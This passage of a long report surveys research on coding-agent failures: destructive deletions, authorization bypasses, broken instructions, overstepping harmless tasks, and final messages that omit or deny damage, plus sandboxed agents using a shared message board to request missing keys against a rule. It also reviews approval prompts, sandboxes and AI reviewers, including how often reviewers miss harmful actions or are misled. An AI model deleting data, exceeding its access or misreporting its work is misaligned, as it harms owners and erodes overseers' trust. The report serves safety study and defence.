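|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation: breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation: deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
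| Authorization bypass: getting around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting: losing track of earlier work or rules | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception: claiming to have done something without evidence of it | 86 | 15.7% |

"Deception" here describes what the agent wrote. Al Hasan and Biswas make no claim about intent.

They rated 176 of the 547 failures as high in severity and 150 as critical, so about 60% fall in the top two of five grades. The critical grade is broad enough to include both the $2,400 bill and the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code, so a critical failure isn't necessarily as disastrous as PocketOS's.

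Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. None dealt with destructive operations or authorization bypasses. Ten dealt with copyright violations, which came up in a single issue. Researchers had mostly studied the risks of tools that only suggest code.

### Why complaints don't give a failure rate

An issue tracker records some failures but not the number of attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Of the 16,586 posts, 547 (3.3%) describe a safety failure.

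Suppose users run one agent a million times and post 100 complaints about deleted files, and run a second agent 10,000 times and post 10. The first agent has ten times as many complaints, but the second deletes files ten times as often (in 0.1% of runs, compared with 0.01%). Someone who sees only the complaints would pick the second agent, even though it is more likely to delete files in any given run.

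The count of failures is also unreliable. The Azure developer didn't notice the mistake for six months, and others may never notice a similar one. A company that loses customers' data may prefer to keep quiet. Hardly anyone opens an issue to report that an agent got stuck, stopped and asked for help.

This last gap undermines Al Hasan and Biswas's finding that agents "rarely fail safely". A collection of complaints would give that impression even if agents nearly always stopped in time. Similarly, bug fixing and set-up work account for more than 65% of the failures, but those may be the jobs that people most often give to agents. In discussing the study's limits, they acknowledge that they can't compare the risk of different tasks. Elsewhere they write that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's autonomy, but their data can't establish this.

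### What ordinary sessions look like

Session logs provide the missing number of attempts, at least for developers who publish them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code projects whose developers had published their conversations with Cursor, Claude Code and other agents. An AI model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass removed unsupported claims, leaving 16,118 episodes.

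In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in another 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to repair. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalised a release without confirmation, and in another, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that nobody had saved to it. The study covered 20,574 sessions, so damage that was hard to reverse occurred in at most about one session in 1,900.

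That is probably the closest public research has come to a rate of serious harm, but the figure is uncertain. The developers volunteered their logs, so private company projects, where an agent is more likely to find production credentials, are mostly missing. The count leaves out harm that nobody noticed and mistakes that a developer fixed without comment. The AI judge also had the most trouble assessing severity. On a sample of 100 episodes, its severity ratings matched the human experts' only 64% of the time, so the true number could be well above or below 11.

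Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of the GitHub failures they studied as high or critical, whereas only about 8.5% of the episodes in the session logs damaged anything. The two severity scales differ, but much of the gap must come from people mainly reporting failures that caused harm.

The low damage in these sessions also depended on someone watching. Few logs show how an episode ended. In those that do, the developer had to push back in 91.5% of cases, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers absorb the mistakes before they can spread. The same agents might therefore do more damage when they work unattended, but the study can't show how much more.

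It compares command-line agents, which people tend to give larger tasks, with agents in an editor. Episodes that damaged a system affected something outside the project 7.8% of the time in command-line sessions and 1.6% of the time in editor sessions. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so the difference may have other causes.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Agents misdiagnosed problems and wrote faulty code less often, while violated instructions and inaccurate progress reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection that supplied 5,785 of the sessions, more than tripled in size between April and September 2026, so a larger count should soon be possible.

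### Incident registries

Serious harm rarely appears in published logs, so researchers have to collect cases from news stories, company statements and security advisories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. Only 184 describe real harm. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated before they caused harm.

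The registry's contents therefore depend heavily on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involve real harm. One research site supplied 75 of those records, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem weakens the registry's evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Real harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants, but most of the assistant records come from researchers who reported a flaw before anyone exploited it. Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts can be used as a failure rate. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

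Wang and colleagues compiled a separate catalogue of 253 incidents as the starting point for their experiments. They used AI agents to compare each record with the most detailed source available. Seventy-six records needed correcting, usually in a number, a date or a model's name, and the source contradicted 2.

One of those two was a story about Swedish television. A headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to human error. When data disappears from a project that uses an agent, the agent is an obvious suspect, and blaming an AI makes a better headline than blaming an employee. An experiment wouldn't have caught this mistake. If researchers had recreated the situation and an agent had deleted the files, they would have shown only that an agent could do it, so somebody has to check what happened before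 trying to reproduce it.

Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for replication, 72 had caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injections. Among the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injections. Researchers had thus focused mostly on a danger that accounts for little of the reported harm, though some attacks may succeed unnoticed.

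The split is more even in the registry of Kumar and colleagues, where 34 of the 81 records of real harm in which a generative AI system acted had no attacker. The difference probably comes largely from the rules for inclusion. Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and they count attack campaigns described in threat reports separately. The figure of 62 out of 72 therefore depends on the catalogue's rules, and another reasonable catalogue could put the share of incidents without an attacker at less than half. On either count, a safety test made up entirely of attacks misses a large part of the problem. Kumar and colleagues examined one well-known test, InjecAgent, and all of its 1,054 cases involve an attacker.

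### Turning an incident into an experiment

A report usually gives a cause, such as a shared database, but nobody can rerun the event without the shared database to see whether the data would have survived. Wang and colleagues approximate such a rerun with ROGUE-AI, the method behind their Medicare test. They rebuild the situation offline with invented data and make a matched control that has the same task, files and tools and lacks only the suspected cause, or hazard. Then they run current models several times in both versions.

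AI agents do most of the building, and a model from a different company reviews each build. Before the real runs, the reckless test program must cause the harm in the rebuilt incident and do no harm in the control. After each session, ordinary code inspects the files and databases to decide whether harm occurred, regardless of what the agent says.

The effect of the hazard is the harm rate with it minus the harm rate without it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, added up over all the replications, the sum is:

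- with the hazard, 64 harmful sessions out of 357, or 17.9%
- without it, 1 harmful session out of 549, or 0.2%
- effect of the hazard, 17.7 percentage points

The subtraction removes any harm that would have occurred without the hazards. There was almost none, so nearly all of the harm came from the hazards that the reports had blamed.

Each of the 357 sessions contained a hazard taken from a publicly reported incident. Most ordinary sessions contain no such hazard, so the result does not mean that GPT-5.6-luna causes harm in one out of six sessions in ordinary use.

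Single replications are also less reliable than the totals. As a check, a second AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. Agents caused harm about equally often in the two sets, in 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But only 6 of the 11 pairs agreed on whether the incident repeated, so the details a builder fills in can change the result.

### How often current models repeated the harm

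Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran each of the five models from the Medicare test on these replications. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the incident sessions and in at most 1% of the control sessions.

The researchers also say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes 23 in which only older or weaker models caused the harm and 16 that worked only after the team revised them. At least one of the five current models caused harm in the original builds of 57 of the 108 replications, a little over half.

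Newer models may do better. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of its incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same replications. This comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, partly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the others.

The choice among the five models made little difference. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models for 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51. A company can therefore expect to gain more by removing a hazard such as a shared database than by switching between these models. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 reports from practitioners and similarly concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the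 system.

### The famous deletions, rebuilt

In the Replit replication, the agent works under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demo app is broken. According to the project's README, the preview, the tests and the live app share one database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its fix deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

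Overall, the five models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the view that the shared database was a cause. It doesn't show how the original deletion happened, because the public accounts don't say that Lemkin's agent was running tests.

Models also varied widely around the average of "about half". GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in its 6 sessions, or in 60 more that the researchers ran to make sure. The choice of model evidently matters a good deal in this situation, although it matters little across the whole set.

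Wang and colleagues also rebuilt other well-known deletions, the Terraform and Kiro incidents, as cloud-management tasks, but no model repeated them, not even the older and weaker ones. They think the reports leave out too much of what came before the harmful command. Grigorev's destroy command, for example, came at the end of a long session. Anyone recreating an incident has to guess this history, and a wrong guess may leave out whatever led the agent to run the command.

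Observing no failures is weak evidence of safety. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 runs of a Kiro replication, but the researchers calculated that its true rate could still be as high as 11%. If agents made such a mistake once in a thousand sessions, a test of 30 sessions would almost never catch it, yet a tool with millions of users would still cause incidents regularly.

The experiments mostly used one simple agent program that the researchers had written, so they also tested two real products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. This test covered ten deletion and publishing incidents, including the screenshot task, which neither product got wrong. Each product caused harm in 3 of its 30 sessions. All six came from one incident, in which an agent reorganises files stored in Apple's iCloud. The files on the computer are empty placeholders for documents kept online. The agent copies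 the placeholders to a new folder and deletes the originals, so the documents are lost.

In the other nine incidents, neither product caused any harm. In the Replit replication, both stopped and asked for permission because of the code freeze. The products weren't just refusing to work, since they completed 22 and 20 of their 30 control tasks. But 27 harmless sessions per product are too few to rule out a harm rate of around 10%. DeepSeek's model, which neither product uses, caused harm in 4 of the same 10 incidents when run in the team's own program.

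### Why the agents took the harmful step

Wang and colleagues then tried to find out why the models had acted as they did. They took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the point just before the first harmful action, and had the same model choose its next action again five times. They repeated this with one change, such as adding a warning about the hazard, removing the part of the task that called for that action, or restating a rule. A change counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

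They found at least one cause in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of these, the task called for the harmful step, the agent had never seen the hazard, or both. The users in these tasks asked the agent to do something like make a repair and check it, not to cause harm, but in that environment the usual way to check a repair destroyed data.

The researchers use the label "never saw the hazard" when a warning would have halved the harm, so it can apply even when the agent already had the information. They had another AI model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions. In many cases, it would be more accurate to say that the agent had the facts but did not put them together.

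In 42 of the 208 sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful action even with a warning directly before it, and no other change helped either, so better information would not have prevented the harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 22 of these sessions and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. Only 14 sessions looked like slips that the model seldom repeated. Another 34 fit none of the categories, perhaps because five attempts per version are too few to detect smaller effects.

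The agents also often failed to report the harm they had done. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%), the final message omitted or denied the harm. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figure was 18 of 49 (37%). An agent may not have recognised the hazard, so these messages don't prove concealment. Either way, an owner who reads only the final message may learn that the search works again but not that the customer records are gone.

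### Overstepping on harmless tasks

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents did more than the user had asked for, using 500 invented harmless tasks rather than rebuilding known accidents. In one task, the user asks for a folder to be tidied up. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

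Over about 7,500 runs, the program around the model affected how often agents overstepped more than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%, so stopping to ask did not seem to hurt completion much. However, the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they are.

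This seems to conflict with the product tests by Wang and colleagues, in which the same model caused harm about as often in Claude Code as in their own simple program. But those tests had only 30 sessions per product, and neither program checked with the user the way OpenHands does. The two studies also measure different things. Qu and colleagues count reading a sensitive file without permission as overstepping, even if nothing is lost.

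Their rates are probably somewhat too high. The code that checked the runs for overstepping found every case in a sample of 50 that a person reviewed, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. All the false alarms came from tasks in which files change between a check and an action, and in most of the results these tasks were among the most frequent sources of overstepping.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may touch. In 76 pairs of tasks, they removed only the paragraph that spelled out the permitted scope. With the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, overstepping rose from 0% to 17.1%. When they also varied the wording, the files and other features, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Clear limits in the request may therefore help a lot in some tasks and very little in others. A test that states the limits in every task can also hide an agent's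 tendency to overstep.

*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, found that agents overstepped in 19.5% of harmless tasks. Its method adapts the tasks to draw out this behaviour, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday work.

### Where the counts agree

Each of these studies has a bias that comes from how its cases reached the researchers.

| Study | What it counts | What distorts the count |
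|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Complaints on GitHub | Users report what they notice and what hurts, and popular tools attract more reports |
| Tang and colleagues | Objections in published sessions | The developers are volunteers, and unnoticed harm is missing |
| Kumar and colleagues | Publicly disclosed events | A few prolific publishers dominate, and safeguards that worked rarely make news |
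| Wang and colleagues | Harm in rebuilt incidents | The incidents were prominent enough to report, and the hazard is always present |
| Qu and colleagues | Overstepping in invented tasks | Every task contains something for a careless agent to get wrong |

A finding that appears in several studies with different biases is more believable than any single percentage. Inaccurate reporting by agents is the best example. It occurs in 22.6% of the episodes in the published sessions, is among the most common complaints on GitHub, and appears in the final messages of the rebuilt incidents, where code was used to establish what really happened.

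Broken instructions are nearly as well supported. They account for 40.4% of the GitHub failures and 38.3% of the session episodes, the largest type in both collections. The two percentages are shares of different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. In the catalogue behind the rebuilt incidents, a broken instruction was the main cause of only 7 of the 72 real-world harms. This doesn't much contradict the other two studies, because they allowed several causes per incident, while Wang and colleagues gave most incidents only one, the cause closest to the agent's decision. Most broken instructions are also too minor to make the news, as when an agent keeps asking for confirmation after the user has told it to stop.

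The studies also seem to agree that agents do plenty of harm without an attacker, but this is partly because the studies of complaints, sessions and invented tasks covered only ordinary use. Only the two catalogues could have shown that attackers cause most of the harm, and they differ on attackers' share.

None of this research shows how likely an agent is to damage a live system in a given month of work, which is what a company would most like to know. The agents' makers are in the best position to estimate it. Anthropic has published the share of Claude Code sessions that start without permission checks, so it evidently counts sessions. Counting the harmful ones would be harder, because a maker that relied on its agents' final messages would miss many of them.

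## Permissions, sandboxes and approval steps

People who use an agent don't have a reliable failure rate for it, so they have to limit the damage it could do. The four main kinds of limit each act at a different point.

| Limit | Where it acts | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Before the action | Any action the reviewer recognises as harmful | Harm the reviewer overlooks or the prompt doesn't reveal |
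| Sandbox | On the computer that runs the agent | Changes outside the permitted folders, and connections to sites that aren't permitted | Harm inside those folders, and whatever a permitted site does on request |
| Narrow or short-lived credential | At the outside service | Requests beyond the credential's scope or after it expires | Harmful requests within its scope |
| Delay or backup | After the action | Permanent loss | The interruption, anything newer than the last copy, and leaks or sent emails |

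Replit's separate databases belong in the third row, because the agent has no credential that can change live data. A credential's scope matters more than its lifetime in limiting an agent's own mistakes. A token that expires after an hour would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds. Short lifetimes mainly help against people who steal tokens, such as whoever used Cline's old npm token. A delay like Railway's 48-hour soft delete still helps when the other three limits have failed.

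### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and its tasks included rebuilding a testing environment.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook Windows junctions for ordinary folders, so the deletion passed through them into the working files. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent wrote.

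The deletion also wrecked the project's Git data, which held the earlier versions of the files. Git normally keeps this history inside the project folder, so the history can be used to undo a bad edit but is lost if the folder is lost. Other developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy. Grigorev's automated backups had the same weakness.

The only source for this account is one developer's post, which has since been deleted, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which a deletion followed links, and GPT-5.6-luna caused the harm in all 30 of their repeat runs.

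An approval prompt would probably not have saved the files. The script was supposed to delete a test environment, so a reviewer would have had to know which of its folders were links to notice the problem. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the test environment could have stopped the script at the first link, if it checked where each file was actually stored. A sandbox around the whole project might not have helped, since the live files may have been inside it. Cursor's sandbox covers the whole project, though a separate setting can require approval for deletions.

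Users of OpenAI's Codex have reported similar losses. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user asks for the agent to be strictly limited to the project folder, to show a preview of large deletions, and to ask for confirmation before deleting a folder and its contents. The user also wants deleted files to go to the Recycle Bin. Windows already does this when a person deletes a file with the mouse, but usually not when a program does it. Railway had made the same distinction between its dashboard and its API.

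### Why a sandbox does not protect a cloud service

Suppose the owner of the small online shop runs an agent in a sandbox that lets it change only the project folder. The agent also has a token for the hosting company, which it needs to put the search page live. It then mistakenly asks the hosting company to delete the shop's database.

1. The command starts inside the sandbox and touches no file outside the project.
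2. It connects to the hosting company's address, which the sandbox permits because deployment needs it.
3. The hosting company checks the token, finds it valid and deletes the database on its own computers.

The sandbox has worked as designed, and the owner's photos and tax records are safe. But the database was not on the laptop, so the sandbox could protect it only by blocking the connection or denying the agent access to the token.

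Default settings determine how much of this protection a user gets. Cursor's sandbox blocks Railway by default, so a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's volume would fail inside the sandbox, and the classifier would have to approve it before it could run outside. But the sandbox allows every address under googleapis.com, presumably because developers download software from there, and Google Cloud also accepts administrative requests at such addresses. By default, sandboxed commands can read most files outside the project too, so one of them might find a saved Google Cloud token and use it to make such a request.

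Hiding the token behind a proxy, as Docker does for Cursor's own sign-in, keeps the agent from leaking it. But if the proxy forwards every request, the agent can still do anything the token permits. To limit that, the proxy would also have to refuse certain requests, or the token would need narrow permissions.

Shared services can weaken a sandbox as well. Wang and colleagues summarise an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had put its agents in sandboxes meant to be isolated, but the agents could all reach an internal package repository. They noticed each other there, and about 1,200 used a message board that one agent had opened.

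Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only site, none of the 70 posted. In a slightly different version with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Wang and colleagues conclude that builders should keep shared services out of a sandbox, since a rule against using them failed.

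### Approvals off and production within reach

A dangerous combination of permissions can last for months without causing any harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, August 2026) described a team in which three developers had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts because the prompts interrupted their work and slowed the agents down. The developers' computers also held credentials that could reach production databases.

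During ordinary debugging, two of the agents each deleted a temporary table in production that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild. A review found that both deletions were authorised and that no production data was lost. Neither counted as a security incident under the organisation's rules.

But the set-up did not distinguish temporary tables from those with customers' records, so an agent that chose the wrong name could have deleted either just as easily. The studies that count complaints, published incidents or actual harm would have recorded nothing for this team. Grigorev's set-up would have looked equally harmless the day before he lost his platform.

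Salomon and colleagues work at Bluebear Security and reconstructed the case from confidential records. They say the case can't show how common such set-ups are. They propose treating the combination of settings as a vulnerability in its own right, with a named owner, and keeping it on record until someone removes it or formally accepts the risk. Closing an alert about one deletion isn't enough, because the same access could lead to a different accident the next day.

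For this team, they recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary write access when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before an agent changes the structure of a production database. Someone should then test every affected computer to confirm that the database blocks such changes without that authorisation. These measures would have slowed the developers only a little, since most debugging requires only reading, and the developers could have left approval prompts off for everything else.

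### How people use approval prompts

Users often turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without them, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing certain commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters, programs that run whatever code the agent writes, so in practice they allowed almost anything. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the company's internal users also allowed every command that starts the Python interpreter.

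Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and the company's August figure was 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users click without reading, and notes that users, by contrast, reject 39% of the agent's plans.

However, the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If nearly every request is harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't affected by fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests it reviewed. People also reject plans because of taste or cost, which are rarely reasons to reject a single command.

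Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more convincing. Each tester worked on a coding task, and at some point Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they knew it was a study and the environment contained none of their own projects. A developer whose customers' data was at stake would probably catch more than one in seven dangerous commands. But a real developer also has deadlines and other agents waiting, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

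A sandbox reduces approval prompts by letting the agent act freely inside it. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox. According to OpenAI, its network rules allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* advises users who get too many requests for routine actions to adjust the sandbox first, rather than make the reviewer more lenient.

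### A second model as the approver

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor offer a mode in which a second AI model judges risky actions in place of the user. In late October 2026, Anthropic extended its version, auto mode, from Claude Code to most of its Claude apps, where it became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans.

In the March design, Anthropic's reviewing model saw the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, as Claude Code's explanation helped persuade Grigorev. Withholding the results hides any text planted in them, but the reviewer may then not know that an address belongs to production. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved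 work. Cursor's reviewer can read files on the user's computer, including a script that a command is about to run.

The makers have published these success rates.

| Reviewer | Test | Share of harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had asked for | 83% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
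| OpenAI, April 2026 | Invented cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted | 90.3% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Invented prompt injections | 99.3% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 89% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 93% |

The first row is the closest to Lemkin's and Crane's accidents because it comes from real sessions. It is also the lowest figure, and because it covers only 52 actions, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

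OpenAI's 99.3% covers only injections meant to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletion and tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say the additional misses were mostly too minor to block.

A reviewer must also let harmless actions through. Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, 100 of them dangerous. At the March rates, the reviewer would stop 83 of the dangerous actions and let 17 run. It would also stop about 4,000 harmless ones, so nearly all its alarms would be false. People would soon ignore such alarms, but a blocked agent can usually try another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

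Automatic review spares people most interruptions. In OpenAI's illustrative example of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have required a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approves 713 of those and refuses 7. Codex then finds a safer way in 4 of the refused cases and asks the person in the other 3. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once.

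OpenAI's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not check a script that deletes files inside the project folder. Anthropic's reviewer checks terminal commands in general, but it could miss a script like the one in September if nothing in the conversation mentioned the links.

#### Is the second model better than a person?

In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Showing every command to both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so review by people this inattentive would have added almost nothing.

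Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

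Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Codex, using 72 prompt injections tried ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, so the reviewer could make little difference in this test. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference, reducing the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

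None of the three companies describes its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the feature a convenience and "not a security boundary". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended isolated environments. Vyskočil and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker who can trick one agent may be able to trick two.

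### Defences tested on rebuilt incidents

The makers tested their own products. Wang and colleagues added defences to about half of the incidents they rebuilt. They took most of these defences from the original reports or the vendors' fixes.

| Defence | Harmful sessions, lowest to highest among five models |
|---|---|
| A simulated user confirms risky actions | 0 of 27 for every model |
| Tracking where data came from before letting it out | None for any model |
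| Checks on the tools, such as narrow credentials and spending caps | 2% to 5% |
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 0% to 28% |

Checks that match the wording of an action are weaker than this suggests, because the same action can take another form.

The result for confirmation shows what an ideal approver could achieve, because the simulated user was a program that approved only actions requested in the task and never got tired. Real people can do much worse, as Anthropic's testers did.

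Confirmation also seemed to make one model less likely to finish its tasks. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation (26%) and 94 of 234 without any defence (40%). Wang and colleagues think the agent probably waited at the confirmation, or the simulated user refused a step that the task needed. However, the two groups contained different tasks, and the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without any defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 with it (78%) and 154 of 234 without (66%). Agents can therefore finish their work when confirmation is required, but some models may handle it badly.

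#### Warnings that name the consequence

Warning the agent takes less effort than other defences. Wang and colleagues tried adding different notes after each tool result the agent received. They tested the notes on the rebuilt incidents that each model had repeated most often, where the models had caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions.

The most effective note named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. When the note named the hazard without the consequence, the rate was 58%. The full warning helped the other four models less, and one of them still caused harm in 62% of sessions. An unrelated note of the same length left the rates between 83% and 98%, so the reduction came from the warning's content.

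Restating the user's rule did much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. This fits Lemkin's experience, where eleven warnings in capitals didn't stop the agent. A rule against changes doesn't help if the agent doesn't treat running the tests as a change to live data.

Developers can only write warnings about hazards they know of, and a developer who knows that the tests erase production should repair the tests. The finding is more useful to people who build tools. A database tool can look up how many records a command would delete, and Terraform already lists what it is about to destroy. If such a tool included this information in the text the agent reads, the agent would be warned even if its user had never thought of the danger.

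### How much to automate

Supporters of full automation have a good case for ordinary work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because keen users adopted it first. Developers can also recover from most errors by reversing a bad edit with version control or throwing away a broken container. Asking for approval before each action that is this easy to undo mainly trains people to click "yes".

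The case for requiring human approval is strongest when an action can't be undone. An automated reviewer that misses one in six overeager actions may be good enough for edits to a project, but not for changes to the only copy of a customer database. Anthropic seems to agree, since it promotes auto mode but advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Limiting human approval to such actions also means people see fewer requests and can give each one more attention.

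It therefore makes sense to automate reversible steps and require a person's approval for irreversible ones, but in practice it is hard to tell which is which. Grigorev thought he was removing duplicates, and the script in September was meant to clean up a test environment. Requiring approval for every irreversible step depends on someone recognising those steps beforehand, and in these cases neither the person nor the agent did.

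Making more of an agent's steps reversible is usually better than asking a person to approve them. A soft delete or a backup that the agent can't reach lets the owner recover even from a mistake nobody foresaw. The agent can then ask for approval only before actions that no backup can undo, such as sending an email, paying a bill or publishing private data. The prompt for these actions, as for Grigorev's destroy command, should show what they will affect. Reviewers may still tire if there are many such actions, as they may under Amazon's review rules.

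This division works less well for people who can't read code. The owner of a dog-grooming salon can judge whether to send an email to every customer, but not whether to approve a change to a database. The platform has to provide the sandbox, narrow credentials and backups for these users, because asking them to approve technical changes would only shift the blame to them.

### What standards bodies recommend

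Published standards largely support using several limits together. OWASP lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models. As Salomon and colleagues summarise it, the 2025 entry gives three root causes: more functions, more permissions and more autonomy than the task requires. It recommends least privilege, human confirmation of high-impact actions, and "complete mediation", which means checking every request against the system's rules.

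The 2026 work of NIST, the US standards agency, emphasises identifying agents, authorising what they do and keeping auditable records. That would address a weakness in most of the cases from 2025 and 2026, where the service receiving a request could not tell the agent from the person whose credential it was using. An agent with its own identity could have fewer rights than its user, and a log would show whether the agent or the user had deleted a table.

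Salomon and colleagues also discuss Agent Baseline, a draft set of controls that includes credentials issued only when a task needs them and approval by someone independent. They argue that such lists still leave a gap in everyday management, because a company can follow each recommendation on paper and never notice that one developer's laptop combines disabled prompts with a production password. They propose that companies search for such combinations, and test whether the agent can still reach production, before anything goes wrong.
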